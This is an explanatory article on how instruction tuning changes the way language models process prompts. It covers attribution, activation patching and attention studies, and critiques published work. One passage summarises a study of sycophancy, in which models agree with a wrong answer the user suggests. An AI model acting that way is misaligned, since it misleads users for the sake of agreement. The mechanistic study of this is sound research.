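# How instruction tuning changes the way language models process prompts

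## Base models, instruction-tuned models and three accounts of the difference

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from web pages. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. To get a model that answers requests, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good responses. This is called instruction tuning, and the broader term post-training covers all training after pretraining. The tuned model has the same architecture as its base model and differs only in its numerical weights, so researchers can give both models the same prompt and compare what happens inside them, layer by layer.

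Given the prompt "Fix grammar errors: She go to school yesterday.", an instruction-tuned model typically returns "She went to school yesterday." and stops. A base model continues the prompt with text that would plausibly follow it in a document. Similar lines appear in worksheets, so the model may well add another faulty sentence or repeat the first, though it sometimes gives the correction.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, illustrate the problem with a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a model should answer but might instead continue with a request for a cake recipe. Jan Leike of OpenAI gave Axios a similar example when the company released InstructGPT, a tuned version of its GPT-3 model (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). He said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to explain gravity,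 relativity and the Big Bang, whereas InstructGPT produced a sentence about people going to the Moon and taking pictures. The failure can also come later in the response. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, gave the base model LLaMA and its tuned descendant Vicuna an email and asked for its tone. Both models began by copying out the email, but only Vicuna went on to describe the tone.

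Hewitt and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. When another language model judged the responses, the base version beat the tuned version on only 2.4% of prompts. But the base version gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. So the base model could already match responses to instructions to some extent, yet it almost never produced a competitive response. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is because it gave every good response a low probability compared with text that wasn't a response at all.

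### How developers tune a base model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Given k pairs of an instruction and a response, it minimises

−(1/k) Σᵢ log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ).

This is still next-token prediction, but the loss covers only the response tokens. The formula does not reward the model for representing the instruction as an instruction. If tuning produces such a representation, it does so because the representation helps predict the response.

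Many developers then train on preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example contains an instruction, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of Alibaba models that all went through SFT and DPO. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used an older method with more steps. It trained a separate reward model on human rankings of responses, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high reward. A "tuned model" downloaded from the web may have gone through any of these stages, so comparing it with its base model does not show which stage caused a difference. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du,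 Li and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the stages by comparing the base model with both an SFT-only version and the fully post-trained one.

The developer also needs to mark where the request ends and the response begins. Fixed tokens do this, and the pattern they form is called the chat template. The template that Hewitt and colleagues use contains, in order, a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end-of-sequence token. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a special end-of-turn token instead of reusing the existing end-of-sequence token, to avoid any meaning that pretraining had attached to the existing token.

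### The path of a prompt through the model

The grammar prompt enters the network as a row of ten or so tokens, each with its own vector. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, according to Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. Leaving out normalisation, a layer performs two additions at every position:

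h = x + Attention(x)

x′ = h + FeedForward(h)

Each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each position up to and including that one. The better the match, the more of that position's value vector the head copies to the current position. Information therefore moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "go" cannot contain anything about "yesterday", which comes after it, so the model can detect that a past tense is needed only at "yesterday" or later. The instruction comes first, so every position in the sentence can draw on it. If the user had put it at the end, the network would have processed the whole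 faulty sentence before reaching the instruction.

The feed-forward layer, by contrast, transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. Wu and colleagues, following earlier work, treat these layers as memories that store patterns from pretraining.

After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing its output vector with the vector at the final position, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In the bare prompt, the final position is the full stop after "yesterday". In a chat template, it is the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a token that contains none of the request's text.

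The model processes the prompt only once. It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache and reads them from there as it generates each new token. The rest of the response depends only on this cache and the words already written. The cache gets large for long texts, so to shrink it, Yang and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model only 4 sets of keys and values per layer for its 28 query heads.

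### Attribution, patching and probes

Attribution gives each prompt token a score for its contribution to each response token. Wu and colleagues define the importance of prompt token xₙ for response token yₘ as a drop in probability:

I(n, m) = p(yₘ | Zₘ) − p(yₘ | Zₘ without xₙ),

where Zₘ is the prompt plus the response so far. If deleting "Fix" makes "went" much less likely, "Fix" scores highly for "went". Deleting every token in turn would take a separate run for each, so in practice they estimate the drop from the gradient, that is, from how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's input vector.

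Activation patching intervenes inside the network. Du and colleagues do it in three runs, with pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They run the true statement s and record the residual-stream vector hᵢˡ(s) at each layer l and position i. They run the false statement ŝ and record its vectors too. Then they run the false statement again, overwrite one of its vectors with the corresponding vector from the true statement, and measure

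M(i, l) = log [ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ], with hᵢˡ(ŝ) ← hᵢˡ(s).

A high value means that this one vector is enough to push the answer towards "TRUE". Cross-model patching uses the same operation with a state from the other version of the model. This is possible because the base and tuned models have vectors of the same size at the same places. Experiments are needed to determine whether a vector has the same effect in both.

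A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal states. The simplest kind subtracts the average vector over false statements from the average over true ones, then classifies new statements by where they fall along the resulting direction. A successful probe shows that a simple rule can extract the information, but the model may not use it. Only an intervention such as patching can test whether it does.

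### Three accounts of what tuning does

Much of this research responds to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues put forward in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for tuning towards what users want) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 selected prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. Human judges found its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and Bard's in 58%. Of 50 responses that the researchers graded themselves, 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

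That is a striking result for so little data, but it concerns the model's outputs. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) fairly objects that such experiments show how far a superficial method can get, but not how much of ordinary tuning is superficial. They also don't show what the 1,000 examples did inside the network. There are three main accounts.

According to the recognition account, tuning mainly teaches the model to recognise the instruction words in a prompt and to keep using them throughout its response. This account comes most directly from Wu and colleagues, who concluded that tuning has both effects. On this account, the base model treats "Fix grammar errors:" like any other text, so the phrase has no special influence on what the model writes next.

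According to the routing account, tuning changes which existing abilities the model uses in response to a prompt, and leaves the abilities largely unchanged. The base model can correct grammar, and may well represent the fact that the prompt is a request for this, but it continues the prompt as if it were a worksheet instead. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) already contained a version of this account, in which tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 had but that prompting alone could hardly elicit. OpenAI based this partly on the fact that its tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which leaves limited room to teach anything new. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a small amount of training can still change something important, and the figure is for one model from 2022.

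The new-capability account holds that tuning builds computation the base model lacked. This seems implausible as an explanation of how a model corrects "She go", but much less so for long worked reasoning. Hewitt and colleagues note that the larger tuning datasets contain reasoning chains and other behaviours that researchers believe are rare in pretraining text.

The superficial alignment hypothesis conflicts with the new-capability account and is compatible with either of the others. To tell all three apart, one needs predictions about the inside of the network, and the definitions yield roughly these:

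| Account | Attribution to instruction words | Base states patched into the tuned model | Tuned states patched into the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Higher in the tuned model, and sustained through the response | Instruction following gets worse, because base states do not single out the instruction | Instruction following improves |
| Routing | May rise or stay level | The content of the task survives; behaviour suffers only if the patch overwrites the signal that selects the ability | Behaviour improves if the patch carries that signal, since the base model can do the rest |
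| New capability | No fixed prediction | The task fails if the patch overwrites a product of the new computation | The task fails unless the patch carries a finished result |

The predictions overlap, and they depend on where the patch is applied. If patching in tuned states makes the base model correct the sentence, the result is consistent with both recognition and routing. If the patch came from a late layer, the result is also consistent with the new-capability account, because the tuned model may have already computed the correction that the patch carries over. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the base model may lack the computation, or may have it but respond to slightly different vectors from the ones tuning produces. Recognition also has two parts, and the first, identifying the instruction, happens while the model processes the prompt, so a patch there can transfer it. The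 second, continuing to use the instruction, depends on what the attention heads do at the response's own positions, which a patch to the prompt does not modify.

The accounts are also compatible. A model could correct grammar through routing and write long proofs through new computation, and recognising an instruction could be what routes the prompt to the right ability. Wu and colleagues report both recognition and something closer to routing, in which feed-forward layers "rotate" knowledge from pretraining towards users' tasks.

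"Routing" is often used loosely for any change that leaves knowledge in place, but it has an exact meaning in mixture-of-experts models, which include some of the Qwen2 family. These models contain a small gating network that assigns each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, and the assignments can be read directly. Most of the models in studies of tuning don't have a gating network. For them, the routing account is testable only if researchers can identify components that perform the task in the base model and a changed signal that activates those components after tuning.

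### Prompt formats and the base model's training data

Any choice of prompt format complicates a comparison between a base model and a tuned one. People normally use the tuned model with its chat template and the base model without one. If each gets its usual format, the prompts differ, and some of the internal difference may come from the extra tokens. If both get plain text, the tuned model runs without the format it was tuned on. If both get the template, the base model has to process markers that may not have appeared in its pretraining data. The words inside the markers probably matter less than one might think, since swapping "user" and "assistant" for "A" and "B" had little effect in one training experiment by Hewitt and colleagues. Patching is harder when only one model gets the template, because it needs matching positions in the two runs and the template shifts every token along.

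Researchers have handled this in different ways. For the email, Wu and colleagues gave both models the same plain text, ending in "Output:". Du and colleagues put four solved examples, two true and two false, before each statement so that the base model also has a pattern to follow and answers "TRUE" or "FALSE". This makes the two runs comparable, but the examples also show the base model what the task is, which is part of what tuning would otherwise have to supply. Such prompts are therefore much more useful for studying how the models judge a statement than how they work out what the user wants.

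The other difficulty is that a "base" model may already have been trained to follow instructions. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training, and they publish the model that results from it as "base". *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes mid-training as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data, with a falling learning rate, to improve skills such as mathematics. The mixture often contains instructions with responses.

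The figures for OLMo 2 are public. Walsh and colleagues drew on a pool of 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, and FLAN made up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model. That comes to more than 8 billion tokens, roughly eleven thousand times the whole training set of *LIMA*. They did remove FLAN documents that overlapped with their evaluation tasks. This protects the test scores, and leaves the base model just as familiar with the form of an instruction. The stage as a whole changed the model a good deal: its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 24.1 to 67.5. Synthetic mathematics data probably account for most of that. In an earlier trial, though, a mixture with FLAN and question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange scored 46.0 on a sample of 200 such problems, against 28.5 for a mixture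 of web and reference text without them. (The two mixtures also differed in other ways, so the gain is not all due to the instructions.)

The successor model goes further, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Its 100 billion tokens of mid-training include 5 billion from FLAN and 1.1 billion from Tulu 3 SFT, a dataset made for supervised fine-tuning. Another 8% or so is synthetic "thinking" data, much of it step-by-step reasoning traces from other models. The developers included the instructions and traces to prepare the model for post-training. Yang and colleagues state that Qwen2's pretraining, like that of earlier Qwen models, also included multi-task instruction data to improve instruction following, but their description of the pretraining data doesn't say how much.

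If a base model has already trained on billions of tokens of instructions, comparing it with its tuned version will tend to show that the ability was there before tuning, which makes the routing account look better than it should. Similarly, the base model may recognize instructions because mid-training taught it to. If the two models differ despite such data, that difference is stronger evidence that tuning had an effect.

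As a precaution, Hewitt and colleagues ran their experiments on two base models. They had no guarantee that the developers of the first, Llama-2-7B, had kept instruction data out of its training. The second was an early OLMo model from February 2024, whose developers had not intentionally included any, and it led to similar conclusions. The Allen Institute released thousands of intermediate checkpoints of the later OLMo 2 along with its final weights, so researchers can also use the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, before the 8 billion tokens of FLAN, as the base model.

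## Attribution of the response to prompt words

The main evidence for the recognition account comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Vicuna and found that instruction words influenced more of the response in Vicuna than in LLaMA. They released the work in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

The prompts came from the test sets of three public collections. Self-Instruct supplied 252 prompts written by people. LIMA supplied 300, mainly questions from sites such as Stack Exchange, and MT-Bench supplied 80 in eight categories. Each model generated up to 300 tokens per prompt, using the most probable token at each step.

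### From removed words to a density score

To derive their estimate of the importance score I(n, m), Wu and colleagues "remove" a prompt token by setting its input vector to zero, so its position stays in the prompt. They then approximate the resulting drop in probability by a straight line:

I(n, m) ≈ (∂p(yₘ | Zₘ) / ∂eₙ) · eₙ,

where eₙ is the input vector of prompt token n. A single backward pass through the network yields this gradient for every prompt token at once. Even with the shortcut, scoring one response took about 100 seconds on two GPUs.

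The raw scores depend on how confident the model is in each response token. A model is usually more confident in a common word such as "to" than in a rare, informative one, so the same drop in probability is not comparable between the two. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues divide each score by the highest score that any prompt token has for the same response token, multiply by 10 and round up. They then set every result of 7 or less to zero to suppress noise from the approximation.

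Suppose that, for the prompt "Fix grammar errors: She go to school yesterday.", the probability of "went" in the response drops by 0.40 without "go", 0.36 without "yesterday", 0.30 without "Fix" and 0.24 without "errors". The rescaled scores are 10, 9, 8 and 6, and the threshold turns the 6 into zero. Nonzero scores are therefore always 8, 9 or 10, so a prompt token counts only if it reaches more than 70% of the top score. Because the scale compares prompt tokens only with each other, some prompt token will get a 10 for "school" even if that word follows almost entirely from the response words before it.

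The last step combines a prompt token's scores across the whole response into a density:

aₙ = Σₘ Sₙₘ / (Σₘ Sₙₘ⁴)^(1/4).

A word's density is the ℓ1 norm of its scores divided by their ℓ4 norm. If "Fix" scores 10 for "went" and zero for everything else, its density is 10/10 = 1. If it scores 10 for four response tokens and zero for the rest, its density is 40/(4 × 10⁴)^(1/4), which is 4^(3/4), or about 2.83. In general, k equal scores give a density of k^(3/4), whatever their size. Because the surviving scores are close together, density is very nearly the number of response tokens that a word influenced, raised to the power 3/4.

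Wu and colleagues reverse this property. They write that if two tokens have the same total importance, the one with the greater maximum has the higher density, and they cite *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* by Hurley and Rickard (2008) for the proof. But Hurley and Rickard study the inverted ratio, ℓ2/ℓ1, which is high when a few entries hold most of the total. They prove that this ratio falls when part of a larger entry moves to a smaller one, so ℓ1/ℓ2 must rise. The same is true with the ℓ4 norm. Scores of 9 and 9 give a density of 1.68, while scores of 8 and 10, which have the same total but a greater maximum, give 1.65.

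The mistaken sentence appears in both the first version by Wu and colleagues and a later revision. The formula itself suits their purpose of giving a word more credit the more response tokens it helps to generate. The results come from the formula, so the mistake should not affect them.

### Densities of followed and unfollowed responses

Wu and colleagues first plotted the rescaled scores, without the threshold, as saliency maps. Each map has the prompt along one axis and the response along the other, with brighter points for higher scores. For the prompt that asks for the tone of an email, Vicuna's map is generally brighter in the instruction than in the rest of the prompt, and lines of the email are bright only in particular spans. LLaMA's map has brighter patches in the email and dimmer ones in the instruction. Both maps contain a diagonal streak where the model copies out the email,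 because each copied word depends on its original.

To test this on more than a few examples, the researchers marked the instruction sentences in every prompt by hand, including background sentences but leaving out template words such as "Input:". They also sorted the responses into four levels, from lowest to highest: random text or mere repetition, useful but badly organised information, responses that missed some details, and responses as good as a person's. They counted every response above the lowest level as "followed", even if it contained factual errors. The unfollowed responses are therefore mostly gross failures, and the comparison does not show whether density distinguishes a careful response from a sloppy one.

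| Prompts | Responses compared | Mean density (standard deviation) | p-value | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Vicuna, followed and unfollowed | 1.23 (0.52) and 0.89 (0.48) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.67 |
| LIMA | Vicuna, followed and unfollowed | 1.62 (0.47) and 1.28 (0.44) | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.74 |
| MT-Bench | Vicuna, followed and unfollowed | 1.46 (0.55) and 0.93 (0.53) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.98 |
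| Self-Instruct | Vicuna and LLaMA | 1.13 (0.54) and 0.94 (0.48) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 |
| LIMA | Vicuna and LLaMA | 1.56 (0.49) and 1.27 (0.43) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.63 |
| MT-Bench | Vicuna and LLaMA | 1.34 (0.60) and 1.18 (0.58) | 0.038 | 0.28 |

Wu and colleagues averaged the densities in the table over instruction words and normalised them to make different responses comparable, so a value of 1.23 does not correspond to a number of response tokens. The last column, which divides each gap by the pooled standard deviation, is easier to interpret. The gap between followed and unfollowed responses is fairly large on all three collections. The gap between the two models is smaller, and their distributions overlap a great deal. If the densities are roughly normal, a randomly chosen Vicuna response has a higher density than a randomly chosen LLaMA response about 60% of the time on Self-Instruct,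 67% on LIMA and 58% on MT-Bench.

The MT-Bench result is also weaker than its p-value of 0.038 suggests. A one-sided test gives that value for 80 responses per model with these means and spreads, while a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Wu and colleagues call only two of the three differences significant, although 0.038 is below their threshold of 0.05. The gap between followed and unfollowed responses, however, doesn't depend on the details of the score threshold. In the first version, Wu and colleagues subtracted 7 from each surviving score, leaving scores of 1, 2 or 3, and followed responses again had the higher density on all three collections.

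In two of Vicuna's responses, density does not match instruction following. One prompt asked for a wordy sentence about project rates to be made clearer, and Vicuna produced a decent rewrite. Yet among the instruction words, only the first three tokens, "The sentence you", had much influence on the response, and "Rewrite" had little. The template words "Input:" and "Output:" also influenced it, although they don't describe what the user wants. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model was relying on ordinary language modelling and may only "pretend" to follow instructions in such cases. It is also possible that the instruction influenced the response in a way the score does not detect.

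Instruction words can also score highly because the response copies them. When asked whether to prioritise job creation or technological progress, Vicuna repeated the question's wording four times with a different ending each time, and the instruction words scored highly throughout. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their density function, which ignores positions and so cannot distinguish copying from sustained guidance. In the first version of their paper, they had also asked whether density could serve as a training objective for instruction following. This example is a reason for caution, since a model could raise its density by repeating the prompt.

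### Other explanations of Vicuna's higher density

Wu and colleagues infer from the two comparisons that Vicuna follows instructions better because it identifies the instruction words more accurately and uses them to guide the response. But the data are correlational, and the causation could run the other way. Any response that carries out a task will contain words that depend on the instruction, so a model that starts its response well for some other reason would show high density as a result.

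Each model is also scored on its own responses. If LLaMA's response becomes repetitive and Vicuna's does not, the two densities describe different texts. Response length matters too, because a longer response has more tokens for a word to influence. Computing both models' densities for each prompt on Vicuna's response and then on LLaMA's would remove this problem. If Vicuna had the higher density on both, the difference would come from how the models process the prompt.

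In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues drew maps for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and Vicuna using the same reference response to a prompt asking for a more professional email about vacation time. Some instruction lines were again brighter in Vicuna's map, and some lines of the email were dimmer. So, at least for this prompt, the difference between the models does not come entirely from their responses. One pair of maps is not enough to tell how much of the average gap would remain if both models were given the same responses.

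Some or all of the gap could arise because Vicuna follows instructions more often, and the published averages allow a rough check. If both comparisons used the same Vicuna responses, Vicuna's overall means imply that it followed about 71% of the Self-Instruct prompts, 82% of the LIMA prompts and 78% of the MT-Bench prompts. If density also depends only on whether a response follows the instruction, and not on which model wrote it, LLaMA's means would imply that it followed about 14% of the Self-Instruct prompts, none of the LIMA prompts and 47% of the MT-Bench prompts.

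The MT-Bench figure is believable, so the follow rate could account for the whole gap there. The Self-Instruct figure is low but possible for a base model. The LIMA figure of zero is hard to believe, because any response with some useful information counts as followed, and a base model surely answers a few ordinary questions. Something else probably contributes to the gap on LIMA. Comparing LLaMA's followed responses with Vicuna's would test this directly. Wu and colleagues labelled responses from both models, but their table of followed and unfollowed responses covers only Vicuna's.

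The two models differ most on LIMA, but this result has a different weakness as evidence of recognition. Wu and colleagues explain the higher densities on LIMA by noting that its prompts typically contain only an instruction. The model therefore has no other text to distinguish the instruction from. A higher density shows that prompt words influenced more of the response, which would fit the second half of the recognition account, that the model keeps using the instruction. It cannot show the first half, that the model picks the instruction out.

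The comparison of the two models reports density only for instruction words, even when the prompt also contains context. If several prompt words had nearly equal influence on each response word in Vicuna, while one word dominated in LLaMA, more words would pass the 70% cut in Vicuna, and density would be higher for both instruction and context words. To show that tuning favours instructions in particular, one would need to measure the density of context words in both models and compare its change with the change for instruction words.

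Position is another possible cause, because instructions usually come at the beginning or end of a prompt. Wu and colleagues split sentences into four equal segments and added up the density in each. Both ends scored higher than the middle in all the models, and the difference was larger in LLaMA before tuning than after. They connect this with "lost in the middle", the finding that models often neglect material in the middle of a long prompt. But their segments, as they describe them, divide each sentence and not the whole prompt, so the result doesn't show whether an instruction gains influence simply because it comes first in the prompt.

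### Accuracy of gradient scores

All of this assumes the importance scores are roughly right. The gradient describes what happens when a token's input vector changes slightly, whereas removing the token sets the vector to zero. Suppose the model gives "went" a probability of 0.99 with the vector for "Fix" at full strength, still 0.99 at half strength, and 0.40 at zero. The true drop is 0.59, but the gradient at full strength is close to zero, so the estimated drop is too. Rescaling cancels any loss of sensitivity that all prompt tokens share, but it can't correct an error that affects only some of them.

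Exact removal would also miss some influence. Without "Fix", the prompt still begins "grammar errors:", which may be enough to get the sentence corrected. Each of the three words could then have a small importance even though the response depends heavily on them together.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes further difficulties with gradient methods in models that generate text one token at a time. Noise can accumulate over the generation steps, and the distribution of scores can differ substantially between methods. Wu and colleagues use one of the methods it lists, Input×Gradient. Altering the prompt instead also has drawbacks, since deleting words can leave text that makes little sense and is unlike what the model was trained on.

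Researchers can test attribution scores by removing the highest-scoring inputs step by step. If the scores are faithful, the probability of the original output should fall quickly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applied two versions of this test to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Its graph method also counts influence that reaches a response token through earlier response tokens. The method outperformed direct attribution to the prompt in all 40 tests, by 11% on average, and by an average of 16% in further tests on mathematics.

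Wu and colleagues' score holds the earlier response tokens fixed and measures only the prompt's direct effect on the next one. This matters for the claim that Vicuna uses the instruction throughout its response. If "Fix grammar errors:" leads the model to begin with "She went", those two words may largely determine the rest. The instruction would then be responsible for the whole sentence but score highly only at its start. Low density in a base model may therefore partly reflect indirect influence. The researchers justify their approximation by derivation but do not compare its estimates with the effects of actually removing prompt words, so it is unclear whether the errors are similar enough in the two models for a fair comparison.

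### Influence from words that are not instructions

Words outside the instruction can also receive high attribution, even in models that have not been tuned. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scored three prompts in five models with a different method, based on whether other tokens in the prompt would have been more probable under the model, given the response. In a prompt with a passage and a question, the label "Question" scored highly in all five models, including gpt-neo, a base model. Labels that the models split into two tokens, such as "Passage", scored lower, so the scores depend partly on how a word is divided. This does not affect the comparison between LLaMA and Vicuna, which divide words in the same way. Three prompts are very few, but the result is consistent with the influence of "Input:" and "Output:" in Vicuna's rewrite of the wordy sentence.

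*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers a better-matched comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version. It studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user suggests, and measures the effects of attention heads instead of gradients. The researchers gave both models multiple-choice questions, with or without the sentence "The answer is (w)." before the final cue, where w is a wrong option. The tuned model kept its chat template, but the wording was the same for both models, and the comparison covered only questions that were usable for both.

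Each head's effect is measured as a normalised difference in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The ten strongest heads in the early layers of the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing the heads by their strength in the tuned model probably exaggerates this ratio, because heads chosen for a strong effect in one model tend to have weaker effects in another. The slope across the early heads, 1.33, is a more cautious estimate of the increase.

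The early heads involved in agreeing with a suggested answer had stronger effects after tuning, even though a suggested answer is not an instruction. Some of the extra influence that Wu and colleagues found may likewise be a general increase in how much the response depends on the user's words, rather than special treatment of instructions. The same heads already had a weaker effect in the base model, which suggests that tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

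## Attention patterns before and after tuning

The instruction "Fix grammar errors:" can influence how a model processes the word "went" only through attention heads. Researchers have compared the heads of base and tuned models in two ways. One is to examine a head's weights, which requires no prompt and shows which words the head would match if it received their input vectors directly. The other is to run the models on text and record where each head attends. A recorded pattern depends on both the head's weights and the vectors it receives from earlier layers, so it can change even if tuning didn't change the head's weights.

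### Word pairs from query and key weights

Wu and colleagues read the weights. Each head has a query matrix and a key matrix, and its raw match between words a and b is

score(a, b) = Σ_d (eₐ · q_d)(e_b · k_d),

where eₐ and e_b are the input vectors of the words, q_d and k_d are the d-th columns of the two matrices, and the sum runs over the head's dimensions. Earlier researchers had scored every pair of words in the vocabulary and listed the highest. Wu and colleagues found such lists redundant, so they worked through one dimension at a time. For each d, they took the 100 words that most activate q_d and the 100 that most activate k_d, which gives up to 10,000 pairs.

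Many of those pairs are meaningless, because a single dimension responds to unrelated words. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if its two words had unusually similar GloVe vectors, which are based on how often words occur together in text. Each word's cut-off was its average similarity to 1,000 frequent words plus 1.96 standard deviations, and a pair had to pass the higher of its two words' cut-offs. The researchers then described the head using the pairs that appeared in the most dimensions.

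They then compared 45 verbs typical of instructions, such as "write", "create" and "classify", with 3,000 frequent verbs. For each verb, they took the heads whose number of pairs with that verb changed during tuning and calculated the share in which the number rose. A share of 50% means that as many heads gained pairs as lost them. They did this for LLaMA and Vicuna, and for Mistral and its instruction-tuned version.

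| Layers | LLaMA: instruction verbs and common verbs | p-value | Mistral: instruction verbs and common verbs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 66% and 50% | 0.005 | 69% and 53% | 0.011 |
| 9–16 | 62% and 51% | 0.13 | 56% and 52% | 0.67 |
| 17–24 | 52% and 51% | 0.88 | 67% and 53% | 0.064 |
| 25–32 | 43% and 49% | 0.49 | 57% and 52% | 0.57 |

In both families, only the first eight layers show a significant difference. Wu and colleagues also claim an effect in LLaMA's middle layers, but that gap has a p-value of 0.13 and could easily be chance, and Mistral's layers 9–16 have hardly any gap. Because there are eight tests, the threshold should also be stricter than 0.05. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by eight. Only the LLaMA result passes that threshold, though the Mistral result still has some value as a replication in the same layers.

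The shares vary widely across verbs, with standard deviations of 27 to 42 percentage points. That would happen if only a few heads changed for each verb, so that many verbs scored 0% or 100%. The p-values are also larger than tests on all 45 verbs would give. If they come from ordinary t-tests, each test used about 20 instruction verbs, perhaps because the others had no changed heads in those layers. The finding of no effect in the later layers is therefore based on little data.

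The method has a more basic problem in later layers, because it gives every head the raw input vectors, whatever its depth. Heads in layer 1 do receive those vectors, apart from normalisation and the adjustment for position. By layer 25, the network has added the output of 24 layers to the vector at "Fix". The original word vector is still part of the sum, but a deep head may respond mainly to what the network has added, such as a signal that this position belongs to an instruction. The word pairs would not show any change in how the head uses that signal.

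The pair lists changed more for deep heads than for early ones. In the last layer, most heads kept between 60% and 74% of their pairs. The changes are hard to interpret, though. One dimension of a late head gained "GPU" with "motherboard" and lost "dense" with "bright", which looks like a sharper focus on computing. But the list for another late head contains both "boost" with "profit" and "crow" with "norman". Wu and colleagues concede that individual pairs often look insightful but together do not show a clear concept for the head.

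Even in the early layers, the result concerns vocabulary. The word "write" has the same input vector in "Please write a letter", where it is an instruction, and in "I write every day", where it isn't, so a head that gains pairs with "write" gains them for both sentences. This fits the recognition account but is far from showing that the head can pick out an instruction.

### Attention to a sentence with and without an instruction

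In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared attention in LLaMA with attention in two tuned descendants, Alpaca and Vicuna, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Alpaca was tuned on 52,000 instruction examples generated by GPT-3, and Vicuna on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users. The models processed about 150 sentences from five English science articles, one sentence at a time.

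For each layer, the researchers averaged attention over all heads and merged tokens into words. They dropped the beginning-of-sequence token and rescaled the rest, so that each row i of the resulting matrix gives the distribution of one word's attention over the words of the sentence. To compare two matrices A and B, they print the formula

D(A, B) = ½ Σᵢ [KL(Aᵢ ‖ Bᵢ) + KL(Bᵢ ‖ Aᵢ)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They call D the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula is a symmetrised KL divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares A and B with their average instead of with each other.

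The difference matters when some attention weights are tiny. Suppose a word divides its attention evenly between two earlier words in one model and 99 to 1 in the other. The printed formula gives 1.13, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.19. If the 99 to 1 split becomes 9,999 to 1, the printed formula gives 2.30, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only to 0.22. So if the researchers used the printed formula, words that receive almost no attention could dominate the results.

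The reference for a large divergence was the divergence between two versions of Vicuna-13B that share their training data and differ only in details such as separators. On plain text, Vicuna-13B was the only tuned model that differed from its base model by more than this reference. But the divergence between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters was well above the reference in all three families.

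Tuning therefore changed the average attention pattern on plain text very little. However, the average can hide large changes in individual heads. If one head out of 32 moved half its attention to a different word, the average would shift by less than two percentage points. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that a few heads can matter a great deal. It examined an empty reasoning block, a piece of the prompt that makes a model answer without reasoning first. About 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it at least 10%. A small set of heads was responsible for most of the block's effect, and further reinforcement learning changed the models through the same heads.

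Gao and colleagues also kept the heads separate in a regression that used the attention of all the heads in a layer to predict how often human readers' eyes moved back from one word to another. On a scale where 100% is the agreement among native English readers, the best layer scored 53.0% in LLaMA-7B and 51.9% in Vicuna-7B. The 13-billion-parameter models scored 55.7% and 54.3%. These differences are also small, although the regression can partly compensate for changed heads by weighting them differently.

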